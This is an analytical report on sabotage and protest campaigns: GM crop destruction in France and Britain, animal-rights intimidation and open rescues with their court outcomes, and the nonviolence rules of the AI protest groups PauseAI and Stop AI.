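Sharp warned that saboteurs must be willing to use force on anyone who discovers them. In Germany in 2011, raiders overpowered guards before wrecking GM trials. The potato trials they destroyed were publicly funded university experiments, years from commercial use, according to Discover's *Seeds of Conflict*. Kerstin Schmidt, who ran the company managing the trials, thought the raiders wanted to weaken German research.

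An even more dangerous attack took place in the United States on 31 December 1999, when the Earth Liberation Front, a covert environmental network, set fire to an office at Michigan State University that worked on GM crops for poorer countries. The fire injured nobody but caused about $1 million of damage. In 2009 a federal judge sentenced one of the arsonists to almost 22 years in prison for this and other attacks. British courts, by contrast, convicted few people of pulling up crops and gave them small fines or lighter penalties.

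Open action could also frighten farmers, even when activists had pledged not to touch anyone. *The GMO case in France*, a hostile history of the campaign by the French plant scientist Marcel Kuntz, describes how Bové and 150 activists went to a farm at Lugos in November 2006 and poured dye into a silo holding 2,000 tonnes of GM maize. The farmer used his gun, without injuring anyone, and drove into two of their vehicles. The courts fined both sides. In August 2007 Claude Lagorce, who grew GM maize to feed his pigs, killed himself on the day of a planned demonstration in his field. Kuntz calls this the worst incident in the harassment of farmers, but nobody has shown how far the protest contributed to his death.

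### English juries and French magistrates

Courts in England and Wales were lenient towards people who pulled up GM crops, convicting them in only two cases. In one of these, which had no jury, the judge praised the defendants' motives and said that any reasonable person would have pulled up more crop trials, and sooner. Defendants could ask for a jury only if the damage was worth more than £5,000, so prosecutors sometimes claimed that activists had done very little damage, while the activists claimed that they had done a lot.

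In France, magistrates tried activists without juries, and courts heard more than 25 prosecutions between 1998 and 2011. Magistrates at Orléans, Versailles and Chartres acquitted the defendants, but appeal courts overturned all three verdicts. Most of those convicted received short suspended sentences and modest fines, though in 2005 a Toulouse court ordered eight leaders to pay €100,000 in damages. Bové spent six weeks in prison in 2003.

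The Scottish cases show more clearly how much the courts mattered. Activists in Scotland belonged to the same networks as those in England and used the same tactics, but magistrates rather than juries heard their cases, and they lost six times between July 2002 and March 2003. A Norwich jury acquitted Alastair Beveridge, who took part in the Lyng action, but a court in Aberdeen convicted his wife, Helena, after she pulled up GM crops in Scotland.

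French activists destroyed crops openly and English activists did so in secret, even though the opposite tactic would have suited each country's courts better. Doherty and Hayes attribute this to the activists' political traditions. The French saw themselves as citizens calling on a republic to do its duty, so a trial gave them a platform. Most of the British were anarchists who did not accept that the state had any right to judge them.

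Openness had drawbacks in both countries. French activists who announced their plans sometimes found gendarmes and angry farmers waiting for them, and in 2006 and 2007 some switched to night raids. But the few thousand Faucheurs who had promised to share the blame were much harder to stop with lawsuits than the handful who acted for genetiX snowball. The two groups had similar rules, so their different fortunes probably had more to do with numbers and organisation. The Faucheurs had a legal fund, well-known leaders and the support of a farmers' union.

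### What kept GM crops out of Europe

Doherty and Hayes call the two campaigns successful "by any yardstick". Britain has never grown a GM crop commercially, and France stopped in 2008. Because the outcomes were so similar, comparing them reveals little about whether open or covert destruction works better. It is also unclear how much either contributed.

The best evidence that sabotage mattered is what happened to GM research in France. In September 2003, 1,400 scientists signed a petition complaining that activists had destroyed about half of the country's field trials that summer. Activists also destroyed about half of the trials in each of the next four years. In 2007 Limagrain, a large French seed company, said it would give up GM research in France if the destruction continued, and it later moved its trials out of Europe. The last French field trial ended in 2013. According to *Worldwide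 study on field trials of biotechnological crops*, French researchers have since had to run their trials in countries such as Britain and Argentina, even though French law does not forbid field trials.

The British evidence is weaker. In March 2004 the government was ready to license a GM maize made by the German company Bayer, but Bayer decided not to go ahead. Activists had held more than 50 protests against the company in the preceding months, but Bayer blamed the conditions the government had attached to growing the crop, which it said made the maize uneconomic.

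Testing of GM crops declined steeply across the EU. Anyone who wants to plant a GM trial must notify the authorities, and Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, counts 1,687 notifications from 1991 to 2001 and 868 from 2002 to 2018. The annual average fell from roughly 160 to just over 50, and by the end of the second period there were only about ten notifications a year.

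Activists attacked many trials in these years. By 2010 Kuntz had listed more than 70 attacks on academic and government research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, according to *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops. The list leaves out attacks on companies' own trials, so the full number was higher. It also cannot show how many trials scientists would have planted without the attacks.

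European law probably explains more of the decline. Notifications dropped by 76% between 1998 and 2001, when EU governments were blocking new GM crops, and companies have little reason to test crops they cannot sell. In Italy, law was enough to end trials. *The history of GM crops in Italy* (Defez, Errigo and colleagues, 2024) reports about 300 trials there between 1992 and 2004. A 2005 law required researchers to follow official protocols for each species, but the agriculture ministry never approved any, and Italy had no new GM trials for almost 20 years. Spain, whose governments were friendlier to the technology, accounts for 422 of the 940 trials notified in the EU since late 2002.

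Politicians had also begun to retreat before the sabotage started. The first American GM soya reached Europe in 1996, during the panic over "mad cow" disease, and the French newspaper *Libération* warned of "mad soya". French ministers were already nervous because of an earlier scandal over blood contaminated with HIV. In February 1997 the prime minister, Alain Juppé, refused to let farmers grow a GM maize that the EU had just approved. Activists destroyed their first French GM crop trial that June.

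Shops then removed much of the market for GM crops. The French supermarket chain Carrefour advertised food from animals raised without GM feed, and EU rules required labels on food made from GM plants. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* notes that the EU has approved more than 60 GM crops for import, yet shoppers in most member states find almost no food labelled as GM. Activists had also pressed the supermarkets, mostly through lawful campaigns and disruptive protests. GM maize was of little use to a farmer if no shop would stock the product, whether or not activists destroyed crops.

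The destruction does not seem to have improved public opinion of the technology. Support for GM food in the EU fell from 50% in 1996 to 26% in 2010, a period that includes the years when activists destroyed the most crops. Experiments on extreme protest suggest that the destruction should have created some sympathy for the protesters' opponents. If it did, the sympathy was too weak to outweigh the food scares and the campaigning. Worry about GM ingredients was much lower by 2019, when 27% of people named them as a concern, although earlier surveys had asked the question differently.

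Sabotage probably did a great deal to end outdoor GM research in France, and it raised the cost of trials in Britain. It mattered much less to the wider rejection of GM crops. When the EU let its members ban GM cultivation in 2015, 19 did so, and most of them had seen few or no attacks. The victory was also partial, because Europe still imports GM soya in very large quantities. Italy alone uses about 5,000 tonnes a day.

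### France's ban and its new offence

Destroying individual fields was clearly not going to stop French farmers from growing GM maize. They planted more of it every year while activists were destroying it. The area grew from about 500 hectares in 2005 to more than 21,000 in 2007, all of it MON810, a Monsanto variety that resists insects.

In the autumn of 2007 President Nicolas Sarkozy held a national consultation on the environment. Kuntz writes that green organisations had secured a promise to ban GM cultivation before the consultation began. When ministers delayed, Bové and 15 others went on hunger strike. On 11 January 2008, after nine days, the government agreed to suspend cultivation of MON810. Crop destruction had helped to put GM crops at the top of the political agenda, but the hunger strike, which harmed only the strikers, finally prompted the suspension.

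France's ban on growing GM maize had weak legal foundations. The European Court of Justice and France's highest administrative court both ruled against it in 2011, and the French court did so again in 2013. Ministers kept finding new ways to renew it, and in 2014 parliament passed a law against growing the crop.

In June 2008, a few months after giving the campaign its biggest policy win, France made destroying GM crops a specific crime. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and a €75,000 fine for destroying an authorised crop, or three years and €150,000 if the crop was a research trial. The law did not stop the Faucheurs, who destroyed all five of Monsanto's remaining long-term trials that year. After about a hundred activists pulled up one of these trials in August, the government for the first time did not issue a statement condemning them.

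### Evidence lost with the trials

Scientists objected that activists were destroying the experiments that could show whether GM crops were safe. ISAAA says most of the attacks on Kuntz's list hit field tests designed to assess safety. Even GRAIN's *Debate through destruction GM crops hit in France*, which is sympathetic to the campaign, describes a ruined rapeseed trial in which researchers had planted wallflowers among the GM plants to see whether genes would pass between them. At Forchheim in Germany, raiders trampled a government-funded trial two years running. According to GMWatch's *More attacks on coexistence trial field*, the trial was meant to study how farmers could grow GM and ordinary maize near each other.

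The activists replied that an outdoor trial is a release, because pollen from a test plot may reach a neighbour's field and cause the contamination the trial is supposed to measure. The magistrates at Orléans and Versailles accepted this argument before the appeal courts overruled them. The Faucheurs did not object to GM research inside laboratories, but the heads of four French public research organisations argued in Innovations Report's *Four public research organisation chiefs condemn the destruction of GMO crops* that field trials are the final way to check results from greenhouses and computer models.

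The activists' argument was much less convincing at Colmar, in Alsace, where the French agricultural research institute INRA was testing vines against a virus carried by tiny soil worms. According to Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson (2010), in *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*, only 70 of the 1,588 plants had GM rootstocks, and the parts above them, which would have flowered, were ordinary vines. The researchers removed all the flowers anyway and laid a membrane under the plot to contain the worms.

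A local committee had helped design the trial. Most of its members opposed GM crops, and one seat belonged to the Confédération paysanne. A winegrower on the committee asked whether the worms could pick up a gene from the roots and spread it. The scientist in charge at first dismissed the question as meaningless, but the committee insisted on taking such questions seriously, and the membrane was one result.

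In September 2009 a man acting alone sawed through the vines. INRA grafted new ones onto the surviving roots, but in August 2010, 65 activists tore up the whole plot and waited for the police. Lemaire and colleagues, who worked on the trial, report that most public reactions supported the scientists, including those of a Green senator and an organic farming association after the first attack. Ministers promised to pay for a fresh start, but INRA gave up the research. In May 2014 an appeal court acquitted 54 of the activists because it thought the government had misjudged the trial's risks when authorising it.

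*Sticky Tactics* (Doherty and Hayes) compares Colmar with two other protests against publicly funded research. One took place in 2012 at Rothamsted, an English research station where scientists had engineered wheat to give off a smell that alarms aphids. Protesters announced the day they would "decontaminate" the field, so the police had time to keep them out. The scientists finished the trial and found that the wheat repelled aphids no better than ordinary wheat (Napier 2025, *How to eat an idea*). If the protesters had destroyed the wheat, its supporters could still be citing the promising laboratory results.

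Britain's farm-scale trials gave opponents even more useful evidence. Enough fields survived the night raids for researchers to publish results in 2003. Fields of GM beet and rapeseed had fewer weeds and insects than conventional ones because of the weedkillers that farmers used with the GM crops. The government then refused to approve either crop. Campaigners who argue that nobody knows whether a technology is safe risk losing valuable evidence when they destroy the tests.

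### Gene-edited crops since 2024

Gene editing lets breeders make small changes to a plant's own DNA without leaving any foreign genes in it. In the 2010s, nine French organisations asked the courts whether newer breeding methods fell under the EU's GM rules, and in 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants did. The movement extended its earlier win to a new technology through litigation rather than crop destruction.

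Governments have since been moving to loosen their rules on gene-edited plants. In 2023 the European Commission proposed much lighter rules for those that could also have come from conventional breeding, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a version in December 2025. England passed its own law in 2023 and began applying simpler rules for such plants in November 2025.

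Italy allowed field trials again in 2023 by dropping the requirement for protocols. In May 2024, researchers at Mezzana Bigli, south-west of Milan, planted rice they had gene-edited to resist a fungus. Unknown people wrecked the plot on the night of the summer solstice. Others destroyed a trial of gene-edited vines near Verona in February 2025.

Defez and colleagues, who include the leader of the rice trial, say that the raid made the evening television news and brought them support from many parts of society. They are not neutral, but the country's three main farming organisations had already come out in favour of gene editing. The French and British raiders of the 1990s faced no such support for the technology from a public frightened by mad cow disease. Some of the rice plants recovered and produced seed. Switzerland has dealt with the threat of raids by setting up a guarded site near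 Zurich where researchers can test GM and edited crops.

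## Animal liberation: intimidation, sabotage and open rescue

Unlike most of the people who wrecked GM crops, some opponents of animal experiments threatened people for years, and in the early 2000s they nearly closed Europe's largest contract testing company. Other activists raided laboratories at night under a rule against harming life. More recently, open rescue activists have taken animals from farms and kennels without wearing masks and have defended themselves before juries. The groups overlapped, and police believed that the leaders of the intimidation campaign were also key figures in the Animal Liberation Front. The courts have still treated the three approaches very differently.

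### Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty

Huntingdon Life Sciences, based in Cambridgeshire, tested drugs and other substances on about 75,000 animals a year for other companies. In 1997 secret filming showed its staff punching and shouting at beagles. Two years later Greg Avery, Heather James and Natasha Dellemagne founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to shut the company down. Avery and James's first campaign had closed Consort Kennels, a beagle breeder in Hereford, after ten months of daily protests and some raids, and their second had closed a farm that bred cats for laboratories.

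Huntingdon was too big to close by picketing its gates, so SHAC turned to the banks, insurers, shareholders and suppliers it depended on. A bank lost little money by dropping Huntingdon, but if it kept the account it could expect demonstrations at its branches and outside its managers' homes. SHAC said it did not encourage lawbreaking, but it published targets' details and reported the attacks that followed. Anonymous activists damaged cars, sent hoax bombs and spread false claims that company staff were paedophiles. In February 2001 masked men beat Huntingdon's managing director, Brian Cass, outside his home. One of them went to prison for three years.

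Many of these firms gave in. The Royal Bank of Scotland stopped doing business with Huntingdon in 2001, as did the insurance broker Marsh in 2002 and the auditor Deloitte in 2003. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of Huntingdon's parent company on the day trading was due to begin.

Huntingdon survived largely because the British government replaced the banking and insurance services it had lost. The Bank of England gave it an account, and the Department of Trade and Industry provided insurance when commercial insurers would not. American lenders refinanced its debts, and it moved its legal home to Maryland, where activists found it harder to identify small shareholders. Drug companies kept buying its services because regulators required animal tests before trials in people. Huntingdon's revenue rose from $93 million in 1999 to $191 million in 2009.

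A supplier could end its troubles by dropping one customer, Huntingdon, but Huntingdon could end its own only by closing. Ministers probably feared that if activists could close Huntingdon by frightening its bankers, they could do the same to a drug company.

SHAC disbanded in 2014, and a year later Huntingdon merged into Envigo. In 2022 Envigo closed a beagle-breeding site in Virginia and gave up about 4,000 dogs. This followed an undercover investigation by the animal rights group PETA and a US government lawsuit over the dogs' treatment, without any attacks on Envigo's suppliers.

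### Newchurch, Cambridge and Oxford

Intimidation worked better against a family business. The Hall family bred guinea pigs for research at Newchurch in Staffordshire, and from 1999 activists harassed them, their workers and local people who dealt with them. In October 2004 activists dug up and stole the remains of Gladys Hammond, the mother-in-law of one of the owners. In August 2005 the family announced that it would stop breeding guinea pigs, and said it hoped whoever had taken the remains would return them. In 2006 a court sentenced three men to 12 years each and a woman to four years for the campaign against the farm.

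The University of Cambridge's plan for a primate laboratory met both lawful opposition and threats. The local council refused planning permission, and animal protection groups argued against the laboratory at a public inquiry. The inspector recommended refusal, but the deputy prime minister, John Prescott, approved the project in November 2003. Two months later the university abandoned it, citing financial risks that were partly due to protesters' activities. The inquiry had delayed construction while costs rose, and SHAC's campaign nearby had shown the university what it might face, so neither lawful nor unlawful opposition alone explains the decision.

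Activists from Cambridge then moved to Oxford, where the university had begun building a laboratory. The main contractor withdrew in July 2004 after shareholders in its parent company received threatening letters, and the site stood idle for 16 months. This time the university obtained an injunction restricting protests, hired builders whose names it kept secret, and relied on firm support from ministers. In early 2006, 16-year-old Laurie Pycroft founded a group called Pro-Test, and hundreds of students and scientists marched in favour of the laboratory. The building opened in 2008. A jury later convicted Mel Broughton, who led the Oxford campaign, of conspiracy to commit arson, and he received a ten-year sentence.

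The sociologists James Jasper and Jane Poulsen had already described this sort of learning in *Fighting Back* (1993), a study of three American campaigns against animal experiments. The American Museum of Natural History and Cornell University's medical college gave up experiments on cats, but New York University kept its experiments on monkeys. Jasper and Poulsen attributed the activists' victories to the institutions' existing weaknesses, such as research that sounded indefensible to outsiders, and to officials' mishandling of the protests. These defeats frightened other scientists into organising. By the time activists reached New York University, potential targets could get advice from professional bodies, and the university defended its researcher instead of hoping the protests would pass.

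Their argument also applies to peaceful campaigns, since a target can learn to withstand any tactic it has seen before. But a campaign that frightens people gives its opponents an unusually strong reason to cooperate with each other, and gives the government a reason to help them.

Italy may offer another example. In April 2013 activists occupied an animal facility at the University of Milan and released mice and rabbits, damaging years of research. *The Challenging Road towards a Unified Animal Research Network in Europe* (Martinez-Sanchez and Leech, 2015) reports that Italian support for medical experiments on animals rose from 33% in 2012 to 49% in 2014. It attributes the increase to scientists who had begun to speak up, especially through a new group called Pro-Test Italia. Martinez-Sanchez and Leech worked for an organisation that promotes animal research, and two polls are not enough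 to separate the effect of the scientists' campaign from a reaction against the raid.

### Sabotage under the Animal Liberation Front name

The Front's rule against harming any animal, human or not, resembles a nonviolence commitment, but the Front lacks the training and enforcement that made the Clamshell Alliance's rules effective. Anyone who follows its guidelines can claim an attack in its name, and nobody can expel people who break them. Activists who wanted to threaten lives often used other names, such as the Animal Rights Militia, so the Front's supporters could say that its own record was clean. Few newspaper readers would have kept track of which name attackers used. In June 1990 a bomb under a British researcher's car injured a baby in a passing pushchair.

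The rule did not always hold even for attacks claimed by the Front. In 2006 people acting in its name left a firebomb meant for a primate researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, on an elderly neighbour's doorstep by mistake. It failed to go off. That summer another researcher there, Dario Ringach, gave up his work on monkeys, plainly out of fear, and told activists, "You win." In 2009 activists burned the car of a third scientist, David Jentsch, who then organised a rally for animal research that drew hundreds of people. Ringach later defended such research in public.

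In the Front's most useful raid for the wider movement, in 1984, activists broke into a head-injury laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania and took about 60 hours of the researchers' videotapes, some of which showed the researchers joking about injured baboons. PETA edited the tapes into a film, and in 1985 protesters occupied government offices for several days. The government suspended the laboratory's funding, and the laboratory closed. Covert activists had obtained the tapes, but people acting openly used them to win the policy change. The case supports covert action as a way to obtain evidence, though breaking equipment would not have had the same effect.

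British courts punished arson severely. In 1997, a court sentenced Barry Horne to 18 years in prison for a series of fire attacks, mostly on shops. He died in 2001 after a hunger strike.

### Long sentences and undercover police

Parliament wrote part of the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 with campaigns like SHAC's in mind. Section 145 made it an offence to commit a crime, or certain civil wrongs, to make someone stop doing business with an animal research organisation. Section 146 covered threats against people connected with such an organisation. Both offences carried up to five years in prison.

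Prosecutors charged SHAC's leaders under the older offence of blackmail, which carries up to 14 years in prison. Hundreds of police officers raided addresses in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands in May 2007. In January 2009 a court jailed seven people for between four and 11 years. James, by then called Heather Nicholson, received the longest sentence.

In March 2006, a US jury convicted six members of SHAC's American branch under a 1992 law, and they were sentenced to between one and six years in prison. Congress replaced that law in November 2006 with the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which protects an animal business's suppliers and associates as well as the business itself. The maximum sentence is one year for minor damage, five years for causing a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, 20 years for more than $1 million of damage, and life if somebody dies.

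Criminal attacks on animal research declined across Europe after the arrests. Martinez-Sanchez and Leech credit better-coordinated policing and "a collapse in public support for extremist activity", but give no figures for how much each contributed.

British police had been infiltrating the movement since the 1980s, and some officers took part in the actions they were supposed to prevent. In 2018 Scotland Yard apologised to another force because one of its undercover officers had helped release thousands of mink from a Hampshire farm 20 years earlier. Bob Lambert, an officer who posed as an activist in the Front, has been accused of planting a firebomb in a London department store in 1987, which he denies. Police interest in saboteurs also exposed people who had never sabotaged anything to infiltration. Lambert joined London Greenpeace, a small lawful group, and helped write the leaflet over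 which McDonald's later sued two of its members.

### Open rescue and the jury

Open rescuers usually film what they find, expect prosecution and hope that a jury will side with them. Results since 2022 have been mixed.

| Rescue | Animals taken | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Utah pig farm, 2017 | 2 piglets | Both defendants acquitted, 2022 |
| California poultry farms, 2018 and 2019 | Chickens and ducks | Organiser convicted on three counts in 2023, two reversed in 2026 |
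| California poultry company, 2021 | 2 chickens | Both defendants acquitted, 2023 |
| MBR Acres, England, June 2022 | 5 beagles | All three defendants convicted |
| MBR Acres, England, December 2022 | 18 beagles | Two juries convicted, two acquitted, 2025–2026 |
| California poultry plant, 2023 | 4 chickens | Defendant convicted, 2025 |

The English trials over the December 2022 rescue come close to a natural experiment on how jurors see the tactic. Eighteen members of Animal Rebellion, now called Animal Rising, had taken part in a break-in at MBR Acres, a Cambridgeshire company that breeds beagles for laboratories. The courts split the defendants into four groups, mainly because they would not all fit in one dock. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Activists cleared of “burglary” after rescuing beagle puppies bred for laboratory testing* (2026), written by a barrister for two of the defendants,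 everyone at the last trial agreed that the defendants had taken the dogs and believed they were right to do so. The jury had to decide only whether ordinary decent people would call that dishonest.

One jury took just under 90 minutes to acquit all three defendants in January 2026. Another deliberated for more than nine hours in March before acquitting five, including the organiser. The other two juries convicted everyone before them. Real Media reports that three defendants convicted in the first trial received 18-month suspended sentences and 120 hours of unpaid work. In 1982, the Court of Appeal assumed that people who take animals from laboratories know the public would consider them dishonest. The four juries split evenly on that point, so their verdicts don't show public approval.

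The rescue was also only partly open. The group used burner phones and did not tell its teams one another's plans, and some members cut through a fence. Several waited to surrender, but the police had to identify others. The group combined the planning of the British crop raiders with some of the accountability of the French Faucheurs. Surprise, which genetiX snowball had given up, helped the group get 18 dogs away.

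Courts have been less lenient towards some other rescuers. BBC News' *Trio guilty of stealing puppies bred for research* reports that three men took five puppies in the earlier MBR Acres break-in. Two received conditional discharges, and one received a 21-month suspended sentence.

In American trials, much depends on what the judge lets jurors hear. Defendants often plead necessity, the defence that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judge Axes ‘Necessity Defense’ in Chicken Rescue Case* (2023), the judge in the 2023 trial over two chickens accepted the prosecution's argument that this defence applies only to protecting people. The jury still acquitted both women.

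Wayne Hsiung, a lawyer who co-founded the American network Direct Action Everywhere, fared worse that autumn. A California jury convicted him of trespass and conspiracy over two mass actions at poultry farms, and he received 90 days in jail. During the second action, which Hsiung advised on but did not join, activists locked themselves to a processing line. The line started moving, and workers stopped it before anyone was seriously hurt.

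In *People v. Hsiung* (2026; Animal Legal & Historical Center), a California appeal court ruled that necessity did not excuse a planned rescue, because it was not a response to a sudden emergency. But the court held that jurors should have heard evidence that Hsiung honestly believed he was acting lawfully, since two of the charges depended on his intent. It reversed those two convictions and upheld one for trespass. Roemer (2026) reports in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* that by July 2026 the state's highest court had been asked to review the case.

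Zoe Rosenberg, another member of the network, took four chickens from a plant in June 2023. A jury convicted her of felony conspiracy and three misdemeanours. The Sonoma County District Attorney's *Zoe Rosenberg Sentenced to 90 Days Jail After Jury Trial Conviction* (2025) reports that she could serve 60 of her 90 days in alternatives to jail. ABC7 News' *Animal rights activist Zoe Rosenberg sentenced for taking 4 chickens* reports that she also faced a restitution order of about $102,000, which she planned to contest. Her penalty was severe for taking four chickens, but far lighter than the prison terms of SHAC's leaders.

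### The Ridglan Farms beagles

Open rescue's biggest success is the closure of Ridglan Farms in Wisconsin, which bred beagles for research, although activists had also campaigned lawfully against it for years. In 2018 a local group, Dane4Dogs, failed to restrict the business through a ballot initiative. It then helped pass six town and city ordinances, beginning in 2020 with the country's first local ban on breeding dogs and cats for research, according to The Daily Cardinal's *Unclawful activity* (2025).

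Hsiung and two others took three beagles from Ridglan in 2017. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024, days before the trial. The activists had wanted a trial to publicise conditions at the farm, so they urged the county to act against Ridglan instead, Lueders reports. Hsiung and two local groups then petitioned a court for a special prosecutor. The judge heard six witnesses that October and granted the request in January 2025.

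The special prosecutor, Tim Gruenke, concluded that Ridglan had carried out eye procedures that broke state veterinary standards. Ridglan denied mistreating its dogs. In October 2025 Gruenke agreed not to prosecute if Ridglan gave up its breeding licence by July 2026. The deal stopped Ridglan from selling dogs but let it keep them for its own research. Gruenke told the Wisconsin programme Here and Now that the case would have taken six months to a year to reach trial, and that appeals could have followed.

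On 15 March 2026 activists broke into Ridglan Farms, a beagle breeding farm with more than 2,000 dogs, and carried out 22, or 30 according to *Beagle breeding farm to shutter for good* (Associated Press, 2026). Hundreds of activists returned in April after announcing their plans in advance, but police drove them off with tear gas and rubber bullets, and they took no dogs. Later that month two animal welfare organisations bought about 1,500 of the beagles, and in June Ridglan agreed to close permanently and release the rest. The last dogs left on 12 August, according to *Ridglan Farms beagles* (Polcyn, 2026).

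The October deal came before either raid, so the raids cannot explain why Ridglan stopped selling dogs, but they may explain why it also gave up its research. The purchase came within weeks of the second raid, and the buyers were groups that offered money and asked protesters to stay away, which looks like a positive radical flank effect. But Ridglan was about to lose its breeding licence and already had a good reason to sell, and the price remains secret. There is a stronger case that the 2017 rescue contributed, because the collapse of that prosecution led to the petition.

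The participants risk long prison sentences. In July 2026 prosecutors charged 47 people over the March raid. Wisconsin Public Radio's *47 Animal Rights Activists Who Raided Ridglan Farms Charged With Felonies* (2026) reports that burglary alone carries up to 12 years in prison. Hsiung and three other alleged leaders face trial in January 2027, and The Madison Focal's *Dane County judge blocks 'rescue defense' in Ridglan Farms break-in trial* (2026) reports that a judge has barred them from arguing that rescuing the dogs justified the break-in. Hsiung and others also face charges of conspiracy to commit burglary over the failed April raid.

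### Peaceful campaigners and the new laws

Prosecutors have also used laws aimed at intimidation against people who had not intimidated anyone, though the clearest cases eventually failed in court. In 2008 a court sentenced Sean Kirtley, who had organised protests against a laboratory in Herefordshire, to four and a half years in prison under the 2005 Act. He served more than a year before the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction. In the United States, prosecutors used the 2006 Act against four Californians who had protested outside researchers' homes. A judge dismissed the case in 2010 because the indictment did not explain what crime they were accused of.

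The conviction of SHAC's American organisers is harder to classify. Prosecutors did not have to show that the organisers had personally attacked anyone, and much of the evidence came from their website. An appeal court upheld the verdict because the site, it found, had helped to coordinate illegal acts and had made threats credible. People can take part in intimidation through speech alone, but a campaigner who reports on other people's crimes cannot easily tell when reporting becomes intimidation.

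More recently, police in Cambridgeshire ran an undercover operation against two campaigners who had followed vehicles carrying beagles from MBR Acres, using tracking devices and hidden surveillance. Prosecutors charged them with stalking and a section 145 offence. A jury acquitted both on all counts after a five-week trial, according to their lawyers in Garden Court Chambers' *Animal rights activists acquitted of campaign of stalking* (2024).

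In February 2026, British ministers added the life sciences to the "key national infrastructure" covered by the Public Order Act 2023, which already included transport and energy. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly disrupts such a site in England or Wales can receive up to 12 months in prison. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the new category covers pharmaceutical research and manufacturing, as well as any place licensed for animal experiments or for breeding animals for them. A minister told the House of Lords that disruptive protest was undermining the country's ability to respond to health emergencies. In the same debate, a supporter of the change pointed out that it added another type of site but no new penalties.

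Peaceful groups complain that they cannot tell what the rule forbids. Naturewatch Foundation's *How we move forward without being silenced* asks whether calling for a boycott of a breeder's suppliers is now a crime. The charity Animal Aid has taken the government to court, arguing that animal laboratories are not infrastructure and that ministers consulted the industry but no animal groups. The High Court has agreed to hear the case, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court Grants Permission for Judicial Review Challenge to Public Order Regulations*. The rule covers disruption even when no one feels threatened, so a nonviolence pledge offers little protection against it.

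Companies can use civil law in a similar way. Ridglan sued Dane4Dogs over a letter that the group described as a lawful boycott. FOX6 News' *Wisconsin dog breeder sues activists, judge hears oral arguments* reports that Ridglan's lawyer called it extortion. SHAC had made pressure on business partners look sinister, and an ordinary boycott can now be called extortion too.

### British opinion and the number of experiments

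The years of intimidation did not turn the British public against animal research. Ipsos MORI polls from 1999 to 2014, the years when SHAC was active, found that majorities accepted medical experiments on animals under certain conditions. In 2014, 64% supported them, according to Martinez-Sanchez and Leech. Most people also felt poorly informed about science, so their support may not have been firm. The polls measured attitudes to the experiments, not to the activists, and they cannot show what people would have thought if SHAC had stayed peaceful.

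Official figures on scientific procedures are even less encouraging for campaigners. British laboratories carried out about 2.7 million procedures on animals in 1999 and more than 4.1 million in 2013, mostly because scientists were breeding many more genetically modified mice. The number had fallen to about 2.6 million by 2024, long after the intimidation had largely stopped. Changes in research methods probably caused both the rise and the fall. Martinez-Sanchez and Leech argue that closing a supplier might even increase the number of animals bred, if laboratories replace it with smaller, less efficient breeding programmes of their own.

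Some lawful campaigns have changed the rules for everyone. Britain stopped licensing cosmetics tests on animals in 1998, and the EU banned the sale of newly tested cosmetics in 2013. In November 2025 the British government published a plan to phase out animal experiments as alternatives become available. Its targets include cutting the use of dogs and primates in certain drug studies by at least 35% by 2030.

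## Nonviolence pledges and violence around AI protest, 2024 to 2026

The two main groups that protest against frontier AI, PauseAI and Stop AI, forbid violence, but only Stop AI plans to break the law. Unlike the Animal Liberation Front, both can expel people who ignore their rules, and both have had reason to. One of Stop AI's founders allegedly threatened to murder staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A few months later, police arrested a man for firebombing the home of OpenAI's chief executive. He had posted on both groups' forums.

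### Two rules against violence

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, traces PauseAI's name to an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, which is now the group's largest funder. The group wants to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems. Its supporters dislike the label "anti-AI". One supporter, commenting under Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, quoted the group's claim that most members consider themselves techno-optimists. PauseAI US, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation.

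People who join a PauseAI protest accept an eight-point code of conduct. In the first point, they promise "to maintain a peaceful and nonviolent demeanor during the protest" and to avoid physical and verbal aggression. In the sixth, they accept responsibility for "complying with all applicable local, regional, and national laws". They also promise to follow police instructions that do not conflict with their rights or safety.

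PauseAI's rules are stricter than those of the Seabrook protesters or the French crop destroyers, who broke the law on purpose. In Sharp's terms, most of what PauseAI does is ordinary politics and hardly counts as nonviolent action.

PauseAI also has a code for its whole community, with penalties ranging from an informal reminder to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities. Neither code includes a training requirement like the Clamshell Alliance's, though Elmore told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers.

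Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after taking part in PauseAI. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to hold illegal protests. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens Stop AI's approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

Stop AI's demands go much further than PauseAI's. In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI and to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It also asks them to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

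The group planned to win these demands through conventional protest and peaceful civil disobedience, mainly by barricading the entrances of AI companies. The proposal says "We will never turn violent" and commits the group to condemning anyone who does. Shortly after the attack on Altman's home, an AI safety advocate reported in *You can't trust violence* that Stop AI counts property damage as violence. If so, its rule is close to the one at Seabrook in 1977, which allowed trespass but forbade damage.

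Stop AI's case for nonviolence is mainly strategic. Its proposal cites Chenoweth's research to claim that peaceful campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones, and that they usually win once 3.5% of the population takes part, or about 12 million people in the United States. Those findings come from campaigns to overthrow governments, and the proposal justifies applying them to AI protest by calling the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI. It also credits Just Stop Oil's roadblocks with ending new British oil and gas licences, although Berglund and colleagues concluded that nobody can say whether the protests changed the parties' positions.

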